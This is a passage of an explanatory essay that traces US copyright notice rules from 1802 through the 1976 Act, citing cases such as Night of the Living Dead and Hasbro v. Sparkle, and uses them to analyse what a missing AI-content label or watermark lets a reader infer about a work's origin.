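# Do the optional copyright notices the US adopted in 1989 tell us how to design AI content labels?

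## Marks on works, and what a missing mark can mean

A copyright notice is a short statement claiming copyright in a work, such as a book, film or photograph, that is placed on copies of it. US law required published works to carry one from 1802 to 1989, and for most of that time a work published without a notice lost its protection. On 1 March 1989 the US made the notice optional so that it could join the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Since 2025 China, the European Union, India and other jurisdictions have similarly required marks on content that AI has generated or altered, and their lawmakers have to decide what happens when a mark is missing.

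### Notices, labels and machine-readable marks

A notice has three parts, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice*: the symbol © (or the word "copyright", or "copr."), the year of first publication, and the owner's name. The office gives the example "© 2017 John Doe". The owner can add the notice without getting permission or registering the work. Lawyers class it as a formality, meaning a step that the law makes an author take before copyright exists or before the author can enforce it. Registration is another formality, and it takes more work because a public office has to take part. A notice is easier to add, but it can go out of date. The Dutch legal scholar Stef van Gompel points out in *Copyright Formalities in the Internet Age* (2013) that it records the facts at one moment and stays on the copy even if the owner later sells the rights. A notice on an old book is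 therefore good evidence that somebody once claimed copyright, but weak evidence of who holds it now.

An AI label is a visible or audible statement to people that AI generated or altered the content. One example is an icon, made up mainly of the capital letters "AI", in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Publishers can put the icon on deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that a person would falsely take for authentic) and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. For audio-only recordings, the usual equivalent is a short spoken disclaimer at the start. The Code is voluntary, but the duty to disclose under the EU's AI Act is binding. The Code also states that the disclosure concerns artificial origin and not trustworthiness, so neither a label nor its absence shows whether a chart is accurate.

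A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can read but the eye cannot. One common form is the watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which in an image is a pattern in the pixels. The other is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file. Companies increasingly use both, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why. Metadata can hold a detailed history, but a screenshot or a change of file format may destroy it. A watermark holds less information but tends to survive longer. Plain text has no pixels, so its watermark is statistical. The AI system uses a secret key to bias its choice of words slightly, and a detector tests for that bias.

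*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) distinguishes watermarks from visible labels. The distinction matters here because a machine-readable mark doesn't help a reader until somebody runs a check or a platform converts the mark into a label. A marked picture can therefore look unmarked to nearly everyone who sees it. Google reported in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (May 2026) that it had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos, and that people had used the checking feature in its Gemini app 50 million times, or about one check for every 2,000 marked items.

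### What the law concludes and what a reader may infer

If an American publisher brought out a novel in 1950 and the printer left off the copyright notice, the novel generally entered the public domain, so anyone could use it, even if the author had wanted protection. If the same thing happened in 2020, the author would still have copyright, and a reader could infer almost nothing from the missing notice about whether copying was allowed.

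A missing mark therefore raises a legal question (what does the law do about it?) and a question of evidence (what may a sensible person believe because of it?). In the 1950 case the legal rule answered both, because under that rule the missing notice was the reason the novel was free to copy. A statute on AI labels can punish whoever left the label off, but it cannot change whether a picture came from an image generator, so a missing label can only be evidence about the picture's origin.

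The companies that run the detectors disagree about how strong that evidence is. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that if the tool finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not make or edit the image, though another company's system might have. OpenAI draws no definite conclusion when its tool finds nothing, since people can sometimes remove the marks. Google's stronger claim fits poorly with the same page's warnings that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that a small edit may never receive one. OpenAI's caution seems right for a single image of unknown history.

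Ordinary readers are likely to be less careful than either company. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) raises the possibility that casual readers will take unflagged posts to be real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises experiments in which unlabelled items gained credibility when only some items carried warning labels.

### The possible effects of omission

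The legal consequence of a missing mark can be called the effect of omission. It can range from destroying a right to changing nothing.

1. Loss of a right. Copyright never arises, or it ends for good. The permanent loss of copyright for failure to meet a formality is forfeiture, and it was the normal result of publishing without notice under the US Copyright Act of 1909.
2. Loss that the owner can repair. The right is in danger, but a timely correction saves it. For works published between 1978 and the end of February 1989, an owner could generally keep the copyright by registering within five years and making a reasonable effort to add the notice to the remaining copies.
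3. Weaker remedies or proof. The right survives, but the owner may recover less in court or have more to prove. Since March 1989 an American owner who omits the notice has risked meeting the defence of an innocent infringer, someone who copied without knowing, or having reason to know, that copyright protected the work.
4. Loss of a safe harbour. A safe harbour shields a platform from liability for what its users post, on stated conditions. If one condition is that the platform labels AI content, a missing label can expose the platform to lawsuits over the content itself.
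5. A fine. Nobody's rights in the work change, but a regulator penalises the company that should have marked it. Under the AI Act such fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.
6. Nothing. The mark is advisory. US law has always treated notices on unpublished manuscripts this way.

The list runs roughly from effects on the right itself to financial effects, but it isn't ordered by severity. Most people would lose nothing they cared about if a holiday snapshot fell into the public domain, while 3% of turnover is a serious sum for any large company. An author bears the first three effects, a platform the fourth, and an AI company or a publisher usually the fifth.

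Van Gompel's classification of formalities covers the upper part of the scale. Constitutive formalities are required for a right to come into being, maintenance formalities keep an existing right in force, and declaratory formalities help an owner prove or enforce a right that exists regardless. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention bars member states from making either the existence or the enforcement of copyright depend on a formality, though only for foreign works, as the American scholar Jane Ginsburg explains in *Berne-Forbidden Formalities and Mass Digitization* (2016). For those works, the treaty rules out forfeiture, even with a period for repair. It leaves some room at the third step. Van Gompel considers it compatible with the treaty to let an owner who used a notice defeat the innocent infringer's defence. A fine on an AI company affects neither the existence nor the enforcement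 of anybody's copyright, so article 5(2) does not restrict it.

Lawmakers may also have different reasons for attaching a legal effect to a missing mark. Ginsburg's *With Untired Spirits and Formal Constancy* describes two camps that want copyright formalities back. One camp welcomes the loss of rights when owners omit a formality, because it enlarges the public domain. Van Gompel calls this the filtering function, in which formalities separate works whose owners want protection from works whose owners do not want it or made a mistake. The other camp wants formalities because they give the public information about who claims what. The first camp sees omission as useful in itself, but it is hard to think of anyone who wants AI labels for that reason, so the case for them has to rest on the information they provide.

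### When a missing mark is informative

How much a reader can learn from a missing label depends mostly on the share of AI-made items that have labels. Suppose that AI made 300 of 1,000 items and people made the other 700, and, for now, that no human work carries an AI label by mistake. If 95% of the AI-made items have labels, the unlabelled items are the 700 human works and 15 AI-made ones, so the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is about 2%. If only 30% of the AI-made items have labels, 210 of them are unlabelled and the chance is 23%. With no labelling, the chance is 30%, the same as the share of AI-made items in the whole set.

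In general, let p be the share of all items that AI made and c the share of those that carry a label. Unlabelled AI-made items are then p(1 − c) of the total. All unlabelled items together are 1 − pc of the total, since the only items to leave the pile are the labelled ones. So:

chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The inputs above are illustrative, but the shape of the result does not depend on them. A missing label is most informative when labelling is close to universal. Before a reader looks for a label, the odds that an item is AI-made are p to 1 − p, here 3 to 7. Finding no label multiplies those odds by 1 − c. At 30% labelling, the odds fall by 30%, which lowers the probability only from 30% to 23%. Labelling has to reach about 59% before a missing label halves the probability to 15%.

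The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made also depends on how much of the content AI made. If AI made 80% of the items and 95% of those had labels, an unlabelled item would have a one-in-six chance of being AI-made. We could fairly presume that a person made it, but we couldn't be nearly certain, as we could when AI made 30% of the items and the labelling rate was the same.

Two of the simplifications are doubtful. One is that no human work gets a label by mistake. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested two deployed text watermarks whose detectors should have wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked writing, and found that the actual rate could exceed 40%. If the example uses 40% as a worst case, and 30% of AI-made items are labelled, then 210 AI-made items and 420 human ones are unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is now 33%, up from 30% before checking for a label. Whenever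 human works are labelled by mistake at a higher rate than AI-made works are labelled correctly, a missing label makes it more likely that an item is AI-made.

The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the reader draws an item at random. Forgers have a strong reason to leave the label off. Suppose 10 of the 300 AI-made items are forgeries and none of them is labelled. If 95% of AI-made items are labelled overall, those 10 make up two thirds of the 15 AI-made items in the unlabelled pile. The 2% figure is then correct for the pile as a whole but much too low for clips that someone would profit from faking.

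The value of c is uncertain, and it differs between the marks that software reads and the labels that people see. Before the European duties applied, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and deepfake labelling in 8%. Those are shares of systems, and one popular generator can produce more pictures than dozens of obscure ones. Hidden marks have probably become much more common since. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, had signed the EU Code by 2 August 2026, when the marking duty took effect. For someone scrolling through a feed, the relevant c is still the share of AI-made items that are visibly labelled.

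### The two questions

US copyright notices are an attractive guide because one country gave the same small mark several different effects over nearly two centuries, then made it optional, and there is a record of what publishers, courts and copyists did under each rule. That record may not predict what will work for AI labels, however. Unlike a copyright notice, an AI label often doesn't benefit the person who adds it, and it may make the audience trust that person less.

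The second question is whether omitting an AI label should have legal consequences or whether labels should stay advisory. The answer to the first question does not settle this, because fining the companies that build the generators could be sensible even if forfeiture is a hopeless model for AI labels. There is some reason to want such a fine, since readers can infer little from a missing label if voluntary labelling stops at 30%.

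## The 1909 Act: publishing without notice lost the copyright

The first federal copyright statute, of 1790, did not require any mark on the book. Authors had to register the title with the clerk of the local district court and then publish the record of registration in a newspaper for four weeks. In 1802 Congress introduced the copyright notice by requiring authors to print the same record on the title page or the page after it. Congress dropped the newspaper requirement in 1831, and in 1874 it allowed the short form "Copyright, 18–, by A. B.", which is close to what publishers print now. This history comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notice of Copyright* (1960), which the office wrote in preparation for a new copyright law.

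Throughout the nineteenth century, authors secured copyright by filing the title before publication and depositing copies. The notice informed readers that they had done so. The courts treated all the steps as essential. In Wheaton v. Peters (1834), a former reporter of Supreme Court decisions sued his successor for republishing them. The Court held that copyright in a published work came only from the statute and that the author had to meet every condition in it.

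The 1909 Act, which governed works published from July 1909 to the end of 1977, reversed the order. Publishing copies with the notice now secured the copyright, and registration and deposit could follow. Authors had been forfeiting their rights by filing late, and Congress meant the change to reduce these accidental losses. It also made the notice, a single line of type, far more important.

### What the notice had to contain and where it had to go

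A full notice had the same three parts as a modern one, and printed books, plays and music needed all of them. Maps, photographs and works of art could leave out the year and use © with the owner's initials, as long as the owner's name appeared somewhere accessible on the work. Artists had complained that the longer notice disfigured their pictures. Until September 1955, © could be used only on pictorial, graphic and sculptural works, so a novel had to carry "Copyright" or "Copr." instead.

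The notice included the year so that the public could work out when the copyright would expire. Under the original terms of the Act, protection lasted 28 years and the owner could renew it once for another 28, so a reader could add 56 to the year to get the latest possible expiry date. Courts accepted a notice whose year was too early, but the owner lost part of the term. An owner who gave too late a year was claiming more protection than the law allowed. In a nineteenth-century case that later courts accepted, a work published in 1846 lost its copyright because its notice was dated 1847.

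The notice also had to be in the right place. In a book, this was the title page or the page immediately following, and courts consistently rejected notices on the last page. Periodicals and sheet music had a few more options. In 1909, a court applying the earlier law dismissed a publisher's case because the notice in its 106-page periodical was on page 51. The court decided that the title page was page 19, the first page of ordinary reading matter with the title and date of the issue.

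By the 1950s, a growing number of judges upheld a defective notice if it gave a copier the essential information. In a 1951 case about Superman comics, the notice named a dummy company that the real owner had set up for promotion. The court upheld the copyright because the wrong name could not have harmed the copier or the public. This leniency did not help owners who had published with no notice at all. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, even a sympathetic court had to hold their copyrights invalid.

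### When a work counted as published

Common law, which judges had developed without a statute, protected a work without any notice until it was published. After that, the author had a federal copyright if the copies carried a proper notice, and no copyright otherwise.

Whether a work lost its copyright could therefore depend on what counted as "publication", which was disputed. The American copyright scholar Jessica Litman notes in *What Notice Did* (2016) that most authorities took it to mean distributing copies to the public. Performing a play did not count. Authors of lectures, plays and music could register them while unpublished, but if they later distributed copies, each copy needed a notice.

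Even when a work had clearly been published, a missing notice on one copy did not prove that the work was free. The Act required the notice only on copies issued in the US with the copyright owner's authority. Harry Henn, a copyright lawyer who sent comments on the Copyright Office's study, listed six kinds of unmarked copy that could mislead a reader:

- a pirated copy
- a copy from which a licensee had improperly dropped the notice
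- a copy that lacked the notice by accident
- a copy published abroad
- a copy published by the US government
- a copy of a work from a country in the 1910 Pan-American copyright treaty

A reader with only one copy, and no notice on it, had good evidence that the work was free to use, but could not be certain without checking where the copy came from.

### The excuse for accidents

Before 1909, one copy without a notice could destroy the copyright in a whole edition. The House committee that drafted the new Act reported that more copyrights had been lost under this rule than in any other way. The committee thought the penalty too harsh for a slip in a single book.

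Congress therefore let the copyright survive if the owner had omitted the notice "by accident or mistake" from "a particular copy or copies". The owner could still sue someone who had copied the work knowing it was under copyright. But an innocent infringer misled by the omission paid no damages, and the owner could not get a permanent order to stop the copying without reimbursing that person's outlay. For these few works, the law already weakened the owner's remedies while leaving the right intact, which is the third effect on the scale in the previous section.

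Courts applied this excuse narrowly. One said that it covered an omission from "one or perhaps a very few copies". Courts generally refused to apply it when the notice was missing from the entire edition, and one refused to apply it to an owner who had misunderstood the law. An omission caused by a printer's worn plate could qualify. In a 1915 case, a damaged mould had made the © in a newspaper unrecognisable, and the defendant had copied the work innocently. The court refused the owner damages but awarded the profits from the copying, because it read the Act as ruling out only damages.

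The innocent infringer also had to show that the missing notice had misled him. Someone who knew of the copyright from another source was liable even if his own copy had no notice, and so was someone who had made an honest mistake for an unrelated reason. The court therefore had to determine what the copier had believed and why, which was unnecessary under the main rule because forfeiture benefited every copier, including one who knew that the author wanted protection.

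### Wrapping paper, a horror film and a speech

In DeJonge v. Breuker & Kessler (1914) the Supreme Court had to decide what counted as one copy. A company owned the copyright in a painting and reproduced it on wrapping paper. Each sheet repeated the picture twelve times but carried only one notice. The Court held that one notice per sheet was not enough, so the copyright was lost. Litman points out that the case fell under the 1870 copyright statute, but judges kept using the case after the 1909 Act replaced that statute. In 1949, for example, a court applied the same reasoning to a chrysanthemum pattern on dress fabric.

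The decision makes some sense, because people cut up wrapping paper, which would have left eleven of the twelve pictures without a notice. But nobody who saw the whole sheet could have thought that the company had given up its rights in those eleven. A designer who followed the rule strictly would have had to scatter notices across the pattern, which the Copyright Office's study conceded would spoil its appearance. The problem was worse for wallpaper, since a notice in the margin of the roll disappears when someone hangs the paper. AI labels raise the same problem when someone cuts a short clip from a long video labeled only at the start.

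*Night of the Living Dead* lost its copyright when its distributor changed the title. George Romero and his colleagues made the film as *Night of the Flesh Eaters*, with a copyright notice on the title card. Before its release in 1968, the distributor renamed it and left the notice off the new card. The film entered the public domain because it was released without a notice, and other companies could sell it without paying its makers.

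The title card was a sensible place for the notice. In 1957 an international copyright committee had listed the frames with the title among the accepted positions for a film. But one change to the card removed the notice from every print, so the excuse for accidental omissions was no use. Henn's list suggests an argument that filmmakers in this position could try. If their contract allowed the distributor to release the film only with a notice, the unmarked prints were arguably issued without their authority. That argument would have depended on the wording of a contract the audience had never seen.

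Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech led to a dispute over what counted as publication. King gave the speech on 28 August 1963 to about 200,000 people in Washington, while radio and television carried it live. The organisers gave reporters an advance text with no copyright notice, and King registered a claim to copyright about a month later. In 1994 the broadcaster CBS used much of its own footage of the speech in a documentary without permission, and King's estate sued. A federal trial court ruled for CBS in 1998, reasoning that King had published the speech by giving it at such a famous public event. Without a notice, the speech would have been in the public domain from that day.

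The appeals court reversed that decision in Estate of Martin Luther King v. CBS (1999). It held that a performance is not a publication, no matter how large the audience. It also held that giving reporters the text to help them cover the event was only a "limited publication", one made to a select group for a limited purpose, and did not end King's rights. The court left open whether the general public had received printed copies in some other way, and the parties settled in 2000 before any court decided that question.

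The film and the speech show how poorly forfeiture matched owners' wishes. Romero's group had put a notice on its film but still lost the copyright. King put no notice on the text for reporters, yet he could still try to claim copyright because the law distinguished between performing a work and publishing it, a distinction hardly any viewer would have known about. An appeals court didn't rule on whether the missing notice mattered until 36 years after the speech.

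### How businesses used the notice

The U.S. Copyright Office wanted to know whether people who used other people's works looked at copyright notices, so its economist William Blaisdell surveyed commercial users. The Office's *Commercial Use of the Copyright Notice* (1960) reports the results. Blaisdell sent out 2,576 questionnaires and got 900 back (35%). Of these, 35 were unusable and 134 came from firms that made no commercial use of copyrighted material, which left 731 to tabulate.

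Of the 720 firms that answered the question, 436 (61%) said they consulted notices in their day-to-day operations, mostly to find out whether a work had copyright and who owned it. Fewer than a third of them looked for the date. Blaisdell also asked what would happen if works carried no notice, as in many other countries. Of 692 firms, 388 (56%) expected their work to become more difficult, 38% expected no effect, and 6% expected it to become easier.

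The averages hide large differences between industries. The table leaves out greeting-card publishers and a mixed group of other firms because few in either group replied.

| Industry | Consulted notices day to day | Expected more difficulty without them |
|---|---|---|
| Music publishers and record producers | 93% | 75% |
| Book publishers | 86% | 77% |
| Printers | 68% | 79% |
| Manufacturers | 68% | 72% |
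| Newspapers | 64% | 35% |
| Periodicals | 56% | 63% |
| Broadcasters | 45% | 44% |

Broadcasters and newspapers could manage without notices because they had contracts. A radio station bought a licence from an organisation such as ASCAP, which represents songwriters and music publishers, and the licence covered the music whether or not anyone had checked the sheet music for a notice. Newspapers got comics and columns from syndicates that had already cleared the rights. These two industries supplied half of the answers about difficulty, and excluding them raises the share of firms expecting more difficulty from 56% to about 72%.

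Contracts moved some of the checking to an earlier stage, where the notice was still useful. A local station could ignore notices partly because the national network that supplied its programmes had read some of them. Three networks sent in late replies, which Blaisdell reported separately. Each used between 2,800 and 3,500 copyrighted items in a typical week and checked the notice on 5% to 25% of them. All three said that losing the notice would make their work harder.

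The survey's weaknesses probably make the notice look more useful than it was. Firms that cared about notices had more reason to reply, and the response rate ranged from 70% among book publishers to 19% among printers. Blaisdell relied on trade associations for his mailing lists, and only 22 of the 50 he asked sent usable ones. He also asked firms to predict how they would cope with a change, and people often adapt better than they expect.

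He did not ask what a firm did when it looked for a notice and found none, although this question matters more for AI labels. A few answers suggest that some firms were more cautious than the rule's defenders implied, and did not treat unmarked works as free to use even though the law usually allowed it. Magazine publishers who did not regularly check notices said they were careful to get permission for printed material even when it had no notice. Some book publishers already behaved as though no notice requirement existed.

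Blaisdell asked how firms would find out a work's status if notices disappeared. About half of those who gave a relevant answer said they would try to get clearance from some source. About one in eight did not know what they would do. Many of these businesses, then, used the notice to start a search for the owner, and they valued it mainly on works that had an owner.

### Notices that were wrong

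A notice could also claim a copyright that did not exist. In 1802 Congress set a penalty of $100 for a false notice, half of which went to whoever brought the case. This reward encouraged some lawsuits for large sums. In 1889 one plaintiff asked for $100 for each of 10,000 copies, a total of $1 million. The court held that printing all the copies was a single act, which could incur at most one penalty, and that no penalty applied because copyright could not protect that kind of article.

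The 1909 Act weakened the deterrent against false notices. It abolished the informer's share and fined people $100 to $1,000 for inserting a false notice only if they had "fraudulent intent". The U.S. Copyright Office's *False Use of Copyright Notice* (1960), by staff lawyer Caruthers Berger, explains the change. Before 1909, a notice stated that somebody had registered the work, which was either true or false. Afterwards, it asserted only that the publisher believed he was entitled to copyright, and he could be honestly mistaken about that. Berger found no reported prosecution under the provision in the fifty years since 1909, though she thought it might still have deterred some people.

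A publisher who left off the notice could therefore lose the copyright, while one who claimed copyright without good grounds, but in good faith, faced no penalty. Even after the Copyright Office refused to register a work, the publisher could keep printing the notice, and had to if he wanted to contest the refusal without abandoning his claim. A rule like this encourages people to mark everything, so readers learn less from the mark. Many notices were also vague about what they covered. A single notice at the front of a magazine, for example, did not distinguish new articles from older material already in the public domain.

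"Happy Birthday to You" is an extreme example of how long a doubtful copyright claim can last. For many years the Warner Music Group collected more than $2 million a year in licence fees for the song. Litman describes compelling evidence that a publisher had issued it without a notice in 1922, which would have put it in the public domain immediately. In 2015 a federal court ruled against Warner on a different ground, that the company had not proved it ever acquired the rights. Until then, anyone who wanted to use the song had to pay the fee or pay for a lawsuit to test the claim.

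### Confiscation, filter and a gift to publishers

Scholars have given two accounts of what the notice rule did. In one, it confiscated copyright from authors who had earned it by their work and had merely made a technical mistake. In the other, it served as the filter that van Gompel describes, and it also allowed American law to be generous about what could have copyright, because most authors whose work qualified would never claim it.

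Litman is more sympathetic to the filter account. The best numerical support in her article is researchers' count of 779 copyright registrations against about 15,000 publications in the 1790s, or roughly 5%. These figures predate the notice requirement, so they measure registration, which took more effort than printing a notice. Foreign authors could not get copyright at all, and the copyright lawyer William Patry thinks that many publishers found the procedure too burdensome. The low share could mean that most publishers did not care about copyright, or that many cared a little but gave up.

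Both accounts can be true, because the same rule applied to very different people. The publisher of a church newsletter who never thought about copyright supports the filter account, and the distributor who forgot to put the notice on Romero's new title card supports the confiscation account. Choosing between them would require knowing what share of omissions were mistakes, and nobody appears to have counted. The House committee's remark in 1909 about how many copyrights had been lost suggests that mistakes were common. The detailed rules about position, names and dates are harder to defend as a filter than the basic requirement, because an owner who printed a notice on the wrong page had already shown that he cared about the copyright.

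Litman argues that strict notice rules helped to move copyrights from authors to publishers, although she doubts that anyone intended this. The notice had to name the true owner, and a wrong name could destroy the copyright. But the publisher printed the title page, and would naturally print its own name unless the author had arranged otherwise. If a dispute reached court, the judge could hold that the author still owned the work, which meant that the notice was wrong and nobody had a copyright. Or the judge could save the copyright by finding that the author had somehow transferred the work to the publisher.

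Judges preferred to save the copyright. The statute required copyright transfers to be in writing, but courts applied this rule only once the copyright existed. Before publication, an author could transfer all rights orally or through conduct that a judge interpreted as consent. Courts came to presume such a transfer when an author handed over a manuscript. In a 1910 case, the writer Henry Dam had sold a short story to a magazine for $85 and insisted that he had licensed it only for publication there. The court held that he had transferred the whole copyright. His widow could recover money for a play based on the story only because Dam had persuaded the magazine to assign its rights back to him.

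Authors who tried to keep the copyright in their own names could lose it altogether. Harriet Beecher Stowe and the elder Oliver Wendell Holmes serialized books in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1859. The early instalments had no notice, and later ones had a notice in the magazine's name. Stowe and Holmes then published the complete books with notices in their own names. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that both copyrights were lost. The early chapters had entered the public domain when they appeared without notice. The later chapters had appeared under two notices naming different owners, so one notice had to be wrong, and either error lost the copyright.

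Litman tempers the confiscation account by noting that the authors and their publishers had earned money from these books for more than forty years before a court declared the copyrights invalid. Most defective copyrights never came before a judge and worked well enough for their owners, so the rule's full severity fell on works that someone had a reason to fight over in court.

Her account of who wrote the notice is relevant to AI labels, because the person who attaches a label may also not be the one harmed when it is missing. Under the 1909 Act, an author could lose the copyright through a magazine's mistake, while the magazine lost only whatever share it had in the work.

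### Alternatives to forfeiture

Congress considered relaxing the notice rule long before it did so. In January 1931 the House of Representatives passed a bill by Albert Vestal that would have made the notice voluntary. If a work had neither a notice nor a registration, an innocent infringer would have owed the owner only a reasonable licence fee. Thorvald Solberg, then head of the Copyright Office, objected to an earlier version because he thought even this limit would in effect bring back a formality. The Senate never voted on the bill. In August 1935 the Senate passed a bill by Ryan Duffy that kept the notice compulsory but extended the excuse for accidental omission to entire editions. That bill failed in the House.

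Authors tended to oppose the notice requirement, which they said was a trap for people who were artists and not businessmen. Broadcasters, film companies and magazine publishers tended to support it because they wanted to know what they could use and whom to pay. At a meeting in the late 1930s, one broadcasting representative conceded that authors need not lose all their rights because a publisher left off the notice. He wanted the law to encourage notices "by making it attractive to do it". Several of the lawyers who commented on the Copyright Office's study twenty years later also favoured a voluntary notice with some advantage for owners who used it.

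At a hearing in 1908, the Chicago publisher George Ogilvie told Congress that the law should put a notice in every copyrighted book or in none. If only some had notices, he said, a publisher who found a book without one would be "up in the air". This is the problem of partial labelling from the previous section. Forfeiture avoided it by taking protection away from most unmarked works. Voluntary notice brings it back, unless the incentive is strong enough that nearly every owner who wants protection uses one.

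Mexico's copyright law of December 1956 required published works to carry a notice with the owner's name and address and the year of publication. If the notice was missing, the author kept the copyright, but the publisher, who controlled the printing, faced a fine of 500 to 10,000 pesos. The education ministry could impose the fine without going to court. Among the copyright rules in the U.S. Copyright Office's survey of foreign laws, this is the closest to a modern fine for a missing AI label. The survey records no fines under the law, so the example is poor evidence of whether publishers obeyed.

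## From 1978 to 1989: a missing notice becomes repairable, then permitted

In July 1961 Abraham Kaminstein, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, gave Congress his recommendations for a new copyright law. In *Copyright Law Revision* (1961), he proposed that the notice stay compulsory but that owners who left it off by accident would no longer lose their copyright.

Kaminstein valued the notice for the information it gave and because it separated works whose publishers wanted copyright from those whose publishers did not. People who issued pamphlets, manuals, company reports and advertisements seldom wanted copyright and did not bother with a notice. Some authors and publishers wanted to abolish the requirement, mainly because owners were losing copyrights through mistakes. Kaminstein agreed that this had happened "in a significant number of instances", without giving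 a figure, but he thought Congress could solve the problem and still keep the notice.

Under his plan, an owner who had accidentally published a whole edition without notice could save the copyright by registering the work within a year and filing a statement of how the omission happened. Anyone misled by the missing notice would owe nothing for copying he began before he learned of the registration. The 1909 Act's rule about repaying a misled copier's outlay would also protect him. If a printer had spent $5,000 preparing a calendar from an unmarked picture, the painter would keep the copyright but would have to let the printer finish the calendar or pay him the $5,000. Under the 1909 Act, anyone in the country could usually have copied the picture permanently.

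### How an owner could repair the omission

Congress passed a new Copyright Act in 1976, and it took effect on 1 January 1978. Copyright now began when an author created a work. Section 401 still required a notice on all published copies, but omitting it no longer ended the copyright at once. Section 405, which is still in the U.S. Code as *17 USC 405*, gave the owner three ways to keep it:

1. The notice was missing from only "a relatively small number" of the copies distributed to the public.
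2. The owner had registered the work already, or did so within five years of publishing it without notice. The owner also had to make a reasonable effort to add the notice to all copies distributed to the American public after discovering the omission.
3. The owner had allowed someone to distribute copies on the written condition that they carry a notice, and that person had left it off.

Meeting any one of these conditions was enough to keep the copyright, but an owner who met none of them lost it. The second mattered most, because it could rescue an entire edition. Congress limited the effort to American copies because it thought owners could not practically police their foreign licensees, according to the legislative notes on GovInfo. *Night of the Living Dead* came out in 1968, under the old law. Under the new one, the third condition might have saved its copyright if its makers had required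 a notice in their contract with the distributor.

Congress was more generous to owners than Kaminstein had been in 1961. It gave them five years instead of one to repair a missing notice and did not require an explanation. Kaminstein had wanted owners who deliberately omitted the notice to keep losing their copyright, but the Copyright Office later decided that a rule based on owners' intent would create "impossible problems of proof".

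These changes prevented much of the accidental loss of copyright that critics had complained about, but still let some works enter the public domain when their owners did not care about copyright. The publisher of a church newsletter who never thought about copyright would not register it, so the newsletter still entered the public domain. Commercial owners were much safer because by the 1980s they were registering nearly every significant work, about 600,000 a year in all, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988). Many of those who forgot a notice would therefore have met the registration half of the repair condition before they noticed the mistake.

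Section 405 also protected innocent infringers, though less fully than Kaminstein had proposed. A copier who had relied on an authorised copy, and who proved that the missing notice misled him, owed no actual damages (compensation for the owner's losses) or statutory damages (which a court can award without proof of loss) for anything he did before receiving actual notice that the owner had registered the work. The court could still make him hand over his profits, and could order him to stop or let him continue if he paid a reasonable licence fee.

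Section 406 treated wrong names and dates in a similar way. A wrong name no longer affected the copyright, so Stowe and Holmes would not have lost copyright in the later chapters of their books because of conflicting names. Someone who had taken a licence in good faith from the person named in the notice had a complete defence, unless the public record already showed the true owner. A date one year too late was now harmless, but a date later than that counted as no notice, which the owner could repair under section 405.

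### Two robots without a notice

The appeals judge Henry Friendly analysed section 405 in *Hasbro Bradley, Inc. v. Sparkle Toys, Inc.* (1985), a case about two toy robots called Topspin and Twin Twist. The Japanese company Takara designed them in 1983. It put no notice on its moulds because Japanese law did not recognise copyright in toys and, by its own account, it did not know that American law did. About 213,000 of the unmarked robots were sold between January and March 1984, mostly in Japan.

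In June the American company Hasbro chose the robots for its Transformers series and took over Takara's American copyrights. Takara then added notices to the moulds and said it made no unmarked robots after August. Hasbro applied to register the designs on 29 November and began selling marked robots across the US in January 1985. Another American company, Sparkle Toys, had copied the unmarked robots in Asia. When Hasbro sued, Sparkle admitted the copying but argued that Takara's sales had put the designs in the public domain. A trial judge ordered Sparkle to stop selling its versions until the case was over, and Sparkle appealed.

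Friendly reasoned that Takara had held an American copyright since it created the designs, but had then broken the notice rule, which covered copies sold anywhere in the world. That left Takara with what he called an "incipient copyright", which nobody could enforce unless the owner repaired the omission within five years. Hasbro argued that Takara's omission was irrelevant because Hasbro had never sold an unmarked robot. Friendly rejected this because Takara could not pass on a better copyright than it had.

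Hasbro therefore had to use one of the three routes. Nobody suggested that the notice was missing from only a small number of copies, or that a distributor had broken a written condition, so the case depended on whether Hasbro had repaired the omission. The unmarked robots first went on sale in January 1984, and Hasbro's registration took effect on 3 December that year, more than four years before the deadline.

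It was less clear whether Hasbro had made a "reasonable effort." Every robot that Hasbro sold had a notice, but Sparkle said Hasbro should also have tried to mark the robots from Takara's first batch. Friendly took the point seriously, because people who had bought those robots in Japan were free to resell them in the US. But Sparkle had no credible evidence that any had reached the American public, so Friendly left the question for the trial.

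Sparkle also argued that Takara had omitted the notice on purpose, and that the law let owners repair only accidental omissions. It relied on a 1982 decision in which a trial judge reasoned that nobody can "discover" an omission he made deliberately. Friendly replied that a new owner can discover what the previous owner did, and a senior manager can discover what a junior one did. He also relied on the House committee's report on the 1976 Act, which stated that deliberate omissions could be repaired. He upheld the order against Sparkle. The federal district court in Rhode Island followed him on deliberate omissions in *Charles Garnier, Paris v. Andin Intern., Inc.* (1994).

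What Sparkle owed depended on whether it was an innocent infringer, and Friendly did not have enough facts to decide that. If Sparkle could prove that the unmarked robots had misled it, it would owe no damages for what it did before it received actual notice of the registration, though it might have to give up its profits. Friendly left open what protection Sparkle should have in a harder case, where it had ordered its toys but not yet put them on sale when it learned of the registration.

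The case shows how the new leniency hurt people who looked for notices. In October 1984, a careful copier could have found no notice on one of the first robots and no entry for it in the copyright register. The design would still not have been safe to copy, because Hasbro's registration took effect that December. A search could settle the matter only after the five years had passed. The shield for innocent infringers reduced the liability for this kind of mistake, but it did not help anyone tell from an unmarked copy whether the design was protected.

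### "Shall" becomes "may"

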